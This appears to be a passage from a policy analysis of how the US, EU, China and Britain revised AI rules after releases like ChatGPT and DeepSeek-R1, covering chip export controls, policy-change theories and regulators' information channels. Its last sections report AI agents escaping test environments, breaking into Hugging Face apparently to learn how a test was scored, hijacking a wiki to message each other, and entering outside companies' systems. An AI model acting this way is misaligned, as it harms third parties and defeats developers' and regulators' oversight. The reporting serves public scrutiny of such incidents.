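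BIS had described advanced chips as goods that China needed and could not make. Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy them suggests that US officials also needed to know how Beijing would respond, because it was prepared to leave its companies short of chips while Huawei and others built up production. Beijing could also have been holding out for better terms. The companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips, and Beijing partly gave way to them.

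### Criticism in Congress

While the H200 licences went through, the administration paused other restrictions. On 30 September 2025, BIS had extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. American companies need a licence to ship to anyone on the list, and BIS usually refuses. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce that autumn, BIS suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

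Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had also put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. DeepSeek could therefore still buy ordinary American goods. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department had added no Chinese company since October, the longest pause in more than a decade. He accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip".

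Republicans objected too. On 31 May, BIS had issued guidance about a possible loophole through which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have obtained Blackwell chips. Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the guidance seemed to let the subsidiaries keep the chips. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report themselves. China's Commerce Ministry condemned the American effort to close chip loopholes, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

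### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still use one remotely in a data centre abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. The opinion made sense when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software, and no one rented thousands of AI chips to train a model. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to close the gap, according to the technology company Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

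BIS issued its own rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is very likely, so sellers have to investigate their customers and who owns them. BIS will decide applications case by case.

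If a data centre starts serving such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators of data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000, which in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

or roughly 760 chips. It would take only 300 to 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s to reach the same total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS counts several data centres as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't get under the limit by splitting a cluster between connected buildings.

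The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 had a combined TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit. The 512 chips used for R1's reasoning stage had a combined TPP of 8.1 million, below the limit. A Chinese developer that already had a strong base model could therefore repeat that stage on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under this provision.

Training a base model would be slow. If 758 H100s ran at a third of their rated speed, they would perform

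758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 training operations would take about five months, and GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 would take more than two and a half years. But if training methods keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a year later the same chips could train a model as good as V3 in about 50 days.

The limit is a weaker barrier to running models than to training them, though BIS wanted to restrict both. Each copy of a model needs only a few servers, and copies do not have to exchange data with one another. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under 760 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres and serve its users from all of them.

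BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media. These systems use many of the same chips as language models. A cloud company could not tell from its usage records whether a customer was ranking videos or training a chatbot.

### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reports are monthly. They will regularly show BIS where American companies put their chips. The House committee had asked for strict licensing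 of exports to Singapore in January 2025.

BIS also gave chip factories fewer ways to show that a design is not a restricted AI chip if the designer comes from a country that now needs a licence. It threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, 18 months after deciding not to enforce it. BIS kept an exception for manufacturing and the clause that extends its chip controls to foreign-made chips worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, companies had not known in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied.

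BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Kessler had defended the department's lighter approach only four months earlier, which may explain why others took over.

The stated reason for the rule was that progress in cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from abroad. R1 was at most a distant cause, since DeepSeek said it had trained the model on its own chips. Smuggling and politics were more direct causes. Jensen Huang, who had argued for sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips. Lawyers also expected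 Congress to examine the administration's record closely. But Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content.

### What each side says it learned

Moolenaar drew the same lesson in 2026 as in 2025. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the end of loopholes that China had used "for years". His committee was already arguing for frequent updates before R1, and DeepSeek gave it a striking example to support that argument.

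Huang had the opposite view, and the administration shared much of it from July 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. In this view, Chinese developers will produce strong models anyway, and it is better for the United States if they use American chips. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right if Chinese chips were close to replacing Nvidia's. It would be wrong if a shortage of chips was still holding Chinese developers back, as DeepSeek's founder had complained.

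The US government changed its chip export policy too often to show whether access to Nvidia's chips would have kept developers away from Huawei. The H20 ban lasted three months, and large sales of the H200 lasted about one quarter. Chinese companies also bought too few H200s to test the effect.

China's government treats the whole sequence as evidence that American supply is unreliable. Its Foreign Ministry called the November 2026 rule economic coercion and accused Washington of breaking an understanding between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, as Stanciuc notes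 in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

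## Did surprise cause the revisions?

The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then promised licences for it three months later. As far as the record shows, officials learned nothing new about the chip in between, so a corrected belief can hardly explain both decisions. Other revisions better fit the surprise account, in which a public release contradicted officials' outdated beliefs about AI and they rewrote their rules. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai gives a brief version of this account for Europe, writing that the rise of systems like ChatGPT made general-purpose models an "unavoidable issue" in the EU's trilogue negotiations.

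Political scientists were explaining sudden changes of policy decades before anyone had a chatbot, and they usually give new information a smaller role.

### Rival explanations

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy for a 1984 book on how governments decide which issues to address. He built on the older "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and occasions for deciding arise separately and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. Kingdon described three streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and the political mood. A policy window opens, usually briefly, when a problem gets attention while a proposal is ready and politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called the advocates who join the streams policy entrepreneurs,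 and wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. If Kingdon is right, ChatGPT's release can explain when a rule changed, but the rule's content should appear in an older proposal.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from a different puzzle, why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) trace it to limited attention. A government can handle thousands of issues simultaneously only by leaving each to a small group of specialists, who make minor adjustments out of public view. Presidents and legislatures can consider only a few at a time, and when they take one up, newcomers who want to change the rules get involved.

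Their example is American crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. One large event or a buildup of small ones can set off such a burst. On this view, an AI release matters because it draws attention, even if the information in it is old.

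*Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, which Thomas Birkland wrote with Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, restates his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm may come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. An oil spill fits this definition. ChatGPT's launch was sudden, and policymakers and the public heard of it at about the same time, but it hurt no identifiable community.

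Kingdon also allowed for a looser kind of focusing event, a symbol that catches on. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive X-ray machine that came to stand for the rising medical costs people had already half noticed. ChatGPT seems closer to that. Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". Birkland now thinks that large events become symbols too, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits it.

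David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the "dilemma of control" in 1980, in a statement quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to the groups that have by then formed around the technology and want it to continue. If so, officials surprised by a technology would learn what to control just as opposition to controlling it was growing. Collingridge favoured choices that people can correct later, which is close to the British ministers' argument for principles over a statute.

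The simplest alternative explanation is that rules follow lobbying, elections, changes of government and trade bargaining. *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making* (Krarup and Horst, 2023) cites a figure of €97 million for lobbying of the EU institutions. *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared the Code of Practice would become a fragile compromise between Silicon Valley's complaints of overregulation and rights holders' complaints of economic loss. Under this explanation, new facts still matter, but mainly because competing interests use them to support their positions.

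### Four tests

These accounts overlap, and a single case can support several of them. Four questions help to separate them:

- Was the provision in an earlier draft? If it was, surprise can explain at most why officials adopted it when they did.
- Did the text move in the direction the new information implied? If it moved the other way, or back and forth, something else was pushing it.
- Did governments with the same information act alike? ChatGPT was the same product everywhere, so large differences point to local interests and institutions. This question is the weakest of the four, because governments may have started from different beliefs.
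- Did officials give this reason at the time? A statement made during the negotiations is better evidence than a later recollection. Even then, politicians would rather say that they learned something than that they gave way.

| Revision | In an earlier draft? | Moved as the information implied? | Same information, same action? | Reason given at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: duties on general-purpose models | Partly: duties on developers in May 2022, if high-risk use was possible | Yes by June 2023; partly reversed by December | No: Britain did not legislate, and France changed sides | Yes, by one of Parliament's lead negotiators |
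| China: Interim Measures | Partly: registry, security assessments and labels | Yes, but industry wanted the same changes | No: China put political content first | No clear statement |
| US order: reporting duty | No | Yes | Partly: the EU also counted compute; Britain relied on voluntary access | Partly: officials cited ChatGPT and deepfakes, hardly ever GPT-4 |
| Britain: testing of advanced models | Partly: the taskforce came before GPT-4, its safety role after | Yes on testing; no on legislation | Partly: the US founded a similar institute | Yes, but Sunak cited researchers' warnings |
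| Chip controls before R1 (October 2023) | No | Yes | Hard to apply: few governments could restrict these chips | Yes, but the surprise was Nvidia's A800 |
| Chip controls after R1 | Partly: BIS asked about cloud customers in 2023 | No: tighter, looser, then tighter again | No: one government reversed itself | Mostly no: officials cited a supercomputer, trade, jobs and data centres abroad |

### The doubtful answers

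In Europe, the answer depends on which provision one means. Kingdon's account fits well for the legal category of general-purpose AI and the idea that the original developer should have duties, because the French articles had existed since May 2022. But no known draft before ChatGPT contained a duty that applies regardless of how the customer uses the model.

Governments settled the Council's text just before ChatGPT's release. That text put off the hardest question, while Parliament, which was still drafting, imposed the duties directly. ChatGPT can't explain the whole difference, since some of Parliament's negotiators had already wanted to cover these models. But the difference makes it unlikely that the French proposal alone would have led to the same duties.

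Surprise does not easily explain the French government's position. By November 2023 it knew far more about language models than it had in May 2022, yet it asked for fewer regulatory duties. A French developer had raised money in the meantime, as Collingridge would have expected. Birkland's phrase about breaking deadlocks seems to describe the European case best. ChatGPT ended the argument over whether to regulate the models, and governments and companies then argued over how.

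Chinese officials would have dropped a guarantee of accuracy if they had learned that models always make some errors, but also if they wanted to please Baidu and revive growth. The final text of July 2023 is consistent with either explanation. The standard that followed in February 2024 is slight evidence that they had learned about the errors, because officials who only wanted to make a concession could have left the wording vague instead of setting a pass rate.

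The answer on an earlier American draft is "no" because none appears in the published documents. But the White House already had specialists in AI and national security, and some of them may have had an unpublished plan for a reporting scheme, as Kingdon would predict. If such a plan were found, the order would look much more like an old proposal adopted when the opportunity arose. The answer on officials' reasons is only "partly" because officials remembered ChatGPT, while the text of the order owes more to GPT-4.

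Between the white paper and Sunak's change of emphasis in May and June 2023, the researchers' warnings changed but the leading models got no stronger. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon designed his framework for ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The products created this ambiguity in Britain, and the researchers resolved it, at least for the prime minister.

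The October 2023 chip rule is the clearest case of an outdated belief in the table, but the three AI releases had almost nothing to do with it. Nvidia's A800 showed that the company could redesign a chip faster than officials had believed. Correcting that belief was not enough to prompt the revision, since BIS left the flaw in place for ten months after officials had seen it.

Analysts in Washington drew opposite lessons from R1, so the question of which policy direction it implied has no good answer. The reversal of policy on the H20 chip is stronger evidence against surprise as the cause of the revisions.

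Through every reversal, BIS kept the limit on memory speed that it had first introduced for the H20, even when it loosened its policy on the H200. Officials had evidently learned something lasting about which chips are good for running models, but they kept changing their minds about whether China should have them.

### What the Commission wanted

Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, studied where the EU's risk categories came from. She analysed policy documents and interviewed policy experts from the Commission and from the outside expert group that had advised it, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*. Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, found that the Commission wanted a common European AI market that could compete with the United States and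 China. Banning a few uses and tightly controlling others, at least on paper, let it present European AI as a brand that people everywhere could trust. Scholars often describe risk-based regulation as a rational way to apply the strictest rules to the greatest dangers, or as a way for an agency to look legitimate, but Paul found that neither fully explains the Commission's choice.

Paul's finding makes it harder to infer officials' beliefs from their rules. The 2021 proposal seems to reflect a belief that AI's danger depends on its use. If the categories were also meant to build a market, the Commission had a reason to keep them even after that belief became doubtful. The two motives can coexist, since a brand for trustworthy AI is worth little if the categories miss the products people worry about. Paul's study concerns the Commission's original design and does not explain why Parliament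 added a different kind of rule in 2023.

### How Parliament talked about AI

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied whether ChatGPT changed the European Parliament's narratives about AI, using parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. They defined a narrative as having characters, such as heroes and beneficiaries, and a plot about what is going wrong or right. Their study, summarised in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that these narratives stayed very stable through the adoption of the AI Act and that ChatGPT's launch had little effect on them. Throughout the period, the documents portrayed those acting on AI positively, expressed confidence that governments could manage the technology, and called for coordinated regulation.

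Goldmann's related paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, illustrates how researchers do this. It compares 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the German Bundestag, using about 1,400 narratives found and coded by hand. In its preliminary results, both parliaments mostly told stories of control, in which AI brings difficulties that good policy can handle. After that, the European Parliament most often told stories of things getting better, and the Bundestag stories of things getting worse.

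Goldmann and Plümer's result is strong evidence against any claim that ChatGPT changed Parliament's general outlook on AI. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that ChatGPT changed which products Parliament thought the law had to mention. Someone could believe from 2020 to 2024 that sensible laws can govern AI and still change their mind about that, and Article 28b is consistent with that belief. But the same defence would protect the surprise explanation from almost any study of attitudes, so the evidence for it has to come from the drafts, which first attached duties to the model itself in 2023.

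*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language-processing software and close reading to analyse speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. But American legislators emphasised defence, Singaporeans linked AI to innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament focused on ethical governance. The Swiss said little, most of it about regulation. This is much what one would expect from Baumgartner and Jones's work, with attention jumping everywhere but each legislature responding in its own way.

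*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examines the discussion of risk in EU policy documents and news articles around the time of ChatGPT and the AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, public understanding of AI, and the effects of risks occurring at scale. Several of these concerns apply more to general-purpose models than to the hiring software of 2021, so the discussion of particular risks may have changed more than Parliament's overall story did.

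### What the process model adds

None of the rival accounts requires asking whether the officials' beliefs were true. A policy window can open for a bad idea as easily as for a good one. Baumgartner and Jones come closest with their "policy image", the mixture of facts and emotional appeals through which people see an issue. The image of nuclear power, for example, shifted from economic progress to danger. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, similarly treats the stories that policymakers tell themselves about AI as a main driver of law, but both stories and images are hard to judge true or false.

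An outsider can check the assumptions in a process model against the world. BIS assumed that slow links would make a chip much less useful for training, the European Commission assumed that a seller knows what a product is for, and the CAC assumed that a company can remove an error for good. Each assumption sits in an identifiable clause, and that was the clause that failed. An observer using Kingdon's theory in 2022 could have predicted that the next burst of attention might bring a new chip rule, but could not have used it to identify the link test as the weak point.

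The approach also involves looking for missing feedback. Petridou and colleagues note that an event may reveal something specialists already knew and that is new only to the most important decision-makers. In that case, it is useful to ask where the information stopped. In Brussels, the warnings arrived after the Commission had handed over its text. In Washington, the people who understood the fuses in Nvidia's chips worked for Nvidia. These failures call for different remedies, so it is not enough to say that officials were surprised in both cases.

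### Where it misleads

The argument that surprise caused the revisions becomes circular if an analyst infers a belief from a rule, sees the rule change, and concludes that the belief was wrong. Birkland admits a similar weakness in his own theory, since nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. Evidence from before the surprise, such as the 2021 submissions on general-purpose AI, guards against this circularity. Evidence from later interviews, such as the evidence of BIS's expectation that a redesign would take years, deserves less weight.

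Describing revisions as corrections also makes a prompt response look normal and any delay look like a fault. Baumgartner and Jones use the thermostat to illustrate how specialists damp down pressure and keep policy where it is, whereas Leveson's thermostat changes what it does to keep the room steady. Governments do some of each. On Baumgartner and Jones's view, it is normal for officials to ignore good information for long periods.

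Leveson's scheme also takes the controller's goal as given. In the chip controls, the goal changed from denying China the best hardware to selling it enough to keep its developers on American technology, with a share of the revenue for the government. Calling that change a correction means taking a side on which goal is right.

The most serious problem with the surprise explanation is that many bodies make a state's policy, and they have different beliefs and aims. Baumgartner and colleagues stress that when institutions have overlapping powers, a proposal blocked in one may pass in another. A rule can therefore change because a different body wrote it. China's economic planners joined the CAC on the Interim Measures, and the resulting text was milder. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the stricter chip rule of November 2026, four months after Jeffrey Kessler, the head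 of BIS, had defended a lighter approach. Nothing on record suggests that Kessler had changed his mind.

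## How officials learn of new capabilities, and how fast they act

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took 120 days to act against ChatGPT and 10 days to act against DeepSeek. The second case was probably easier because the Garante had already worked out with OpenAI what to demand of a chatbot company. After a release, officials usually have to learn what has changed and then agree on a response. Since 2023, several governments have set up channels to help officials learn of changes sooner, and two events in 2026 tested these channels.

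### Days from release to response

| Release | Government step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | 120 |
| ChatGPT | China publishes its draft measures | 132 |
| ChatGPT | European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act | 196 |
| ChatGPT | China publishes the final Interim Measures | 225 |
| ChatGPT | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 |
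| ChatGPT | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 976 |
| ChatGPT | The Commission can enforce those duties | 1,341 |
| GPT-4 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 230 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Italy's Garante orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | United States requires a licence for the H20 | 79 |

China was the quickest to write general rules for chatbots, partly because one agency could publish a draft by itself. The EU's AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the 27 member governments.

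The counts depend heavily on the starting date. Biden's advisers talked about ChatGPT far more than GPT-4, and his executive order came 334 days after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so an official who knew about it then would have had 14 months to prepare. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online 140 days before the H20 restriction. That restriction may not belong in the table, since the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

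Much of the work had also begun before the releases. Parliament's 196 days look short because its negotiators had published a draft report seven months before ChatGPT came out. China's internet regulator could reuse its algorithm registry and rules on synthetic media.

The counts also do not measure quality. China's draft of April 2023 required a level of accuracy that no language model can guarantee, and the regulator took another 93 days to replace that requirement with one companies could meet. The table omits governments that never finished a law, such as Canada, whose bill died, and Britain, which still has no AI statute.

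Governments can be slow to act even when they are well informed. Officials already knew about a flaw in BIS's 2022 chip rule, but the agency took ten months to correct it, so better information would not have shortened the delay.

### What the testing institutes can see

The British AI Security Institute grew out of the taskforce that Rishi Sunak made permanent at Bletchley Park. Developers give it models to test, often before release, and it publishes reports and briefs ministers privately. One of these briefings, on how little human involvement AI development might soon need, contributed to Andy Burnham's alarm in November 2026.

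This channel works only as long as companies choose to lend their models, because the institute has no statutory power to demand one. Officials also learn about the model but very little about the company. Testers can find out that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not that it escaped its developer's test environment last month. They find only the abilities that somebody thought to look for.

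The United States built a similar body, the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign models. CAISI can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after the developer publishes the weights. It published its tests of DeepSeek's models 253 days after R1's release.

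CAISI has the same weakness as the British institute, and it also works under a commerce secretary who can decide which models matter and who presented its DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance. The results were still useful, but a secretary who wants to promote American dominance can't be relied on to pass on bad news about American companies.

### The American reporting duty

For about a year, Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report to the federal government, so officials did not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. The requirement ended as a result of the 2024 election, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

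The order covered models still in development, whether or not the company ever sold them, which the EU's rules may turn out not to do. But it required companies to report plans and test results, not accidents, and BIS had proposed collecting the reports every three months. If the requirement had still been in force in July 2026, officials would have known that OpenAI was training and testing very capable models, but they might not have heard that one had got out.

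### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the widest set of channels for learning of new capabilities. Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it could deal with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler considers that title misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Supervision before August had been very cooperative, and the AI Office wrote the new questions on the assumption that developers had used the time to prepare their documents. It sent extra questions to developers of models with systemic risk.

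The requests went to more than 30 developers. They covered how companies protect their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor use after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Soares quotes Risto Uuk, who helped shape these provisions, as calling information requests a necessary first step that cannot enforce the Act alone. Developers write their own answers, but the Commission can fine them for incomplete ones.

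The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Machinery Goes Live with Scientific Panel Appointment*. The panel advises on general-purpose models and can formally alert the office to a model it considers dangerous. Its members rely on public information and what the office obtains for them, so they are better at interpreting information than at finding it.

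Three more channels opened in August. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaint form open to anyone, another for companies that build on another company's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with a developer. National regulators, who will enforce the rules on hiring tools and other high-risk systems, were less ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

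Staff numbers limit all of this. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 145 people, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement, if the 2027 budget allows it.

### Incident reports and a German wiki

Incident reporting is the part of the EU system most like accident reporting in aviation. The developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents to the office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

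In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. They made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

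OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. In a public statement quoted by Euronews (2026), it conceded that the AI community has no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" and promised to propose one. Misalignment means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. The Commission has since confirmed that it received a report about the wiki but will not say when, although the legal test is whether OpenAI delayed.

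In another case, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required.

Officials receive an incident report only if the developer notices the incident and decides that it qualifies as one. The whistleblower form partly solves this, since employees may know of an accident weeks before their company admits it, but it can't help if nobody at the company has noticed the accident.

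### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but restricted access because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that it could have greatly helped criminals. It had found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms access so that they could fix the vulnerabilities first.

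The British institute published its own tests of Mythos's cyber abilities within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. Testing on that scale takes time, so the institute probably had the model by the day of the announcement. The government then wrote to business leaders. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued from this episode that Britain has technical skill but relies on companies' goodwill, while the EU has legal powers and should acquire the skill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

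The Commission learned of Mythos's abilities from Anthropic, which briefed it on technical details of the cyber risks, but the Commission could not test the model at first. After several meetings, it still had no access in May, according to Brussels Signal (2026). In Brussels that month, Anthropic was contrasted with OpenAI, which was "proactively offering" access to a comparable model, according to a report carried by the American radio station KFGO. In June, after months of EU requests, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos, The Next Web reports.

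The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and officials expected those powers to change the situation. Anthropic may have given way partly because August was approaching. It had also signed the Code of Practice, which already required it to manage cyber risks, so the legal position was less one-sided than the months of waiting suggest.

In Washington, CAISI's inherited agreement with Anthropic gave it a possible way to access the model before release. The clearest policy step came on 5 May, when CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the Anthropic agreement, these were voluntary.

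Mythos is about the best case for the new channels. Anthropic recognised the danger, told governments about it and held the model back, so officials in London and Brussels could at least discuss the risk before criminals had the tool. But all of this began with Anthropic's own decision, and OpenAI planned to release its comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with fewer restrictions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

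In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

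Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It informed law enforcement and published an account on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The officials who knew before the public were in law enforcement. They had heard from the victim, a company, and knew only that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. None of the channels that governments had built for AI since 2023 appears to have carried the news first. Two days after OpenAI's statement, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and the FBI declined to comment.

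According to 高, Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response up to the end of July as "silence".

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May, nearly two months before the break-in. With the RubyGems case and the wiki, this was one of three incidents involving OpenAI's agents that spring. A regulator who had heard about all three promptly would have had good reason to ask OpenAI about its test environments before July.

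Fortune (2026) found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said the transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the incidents.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

Other developers soon reported similar accidents. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, judged what they volunteered insufficient, and sent both formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said the office's requests partly concerned whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out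 of.

The AI Act may not give the office power over such accidents. It regulates products, and many of the duties it imposes begin when a company places a model on the EU market. It also exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that it never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply in such cases.

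The Commission takes the broader view that duties to manage systemic risk last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. This fits the purpose of the rules better, since a model can do harm from inside a laboratory. But the drafters had in mind a developer that trains a model, tests it safely and then sells it. Their belief that danger reaches the public through the market was reasonable in 2023, and they wrote it into the law's basic terms.

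The office may be able to avoid the hardest version of the question. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part in the break-in. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the office could start from its duties for that model.

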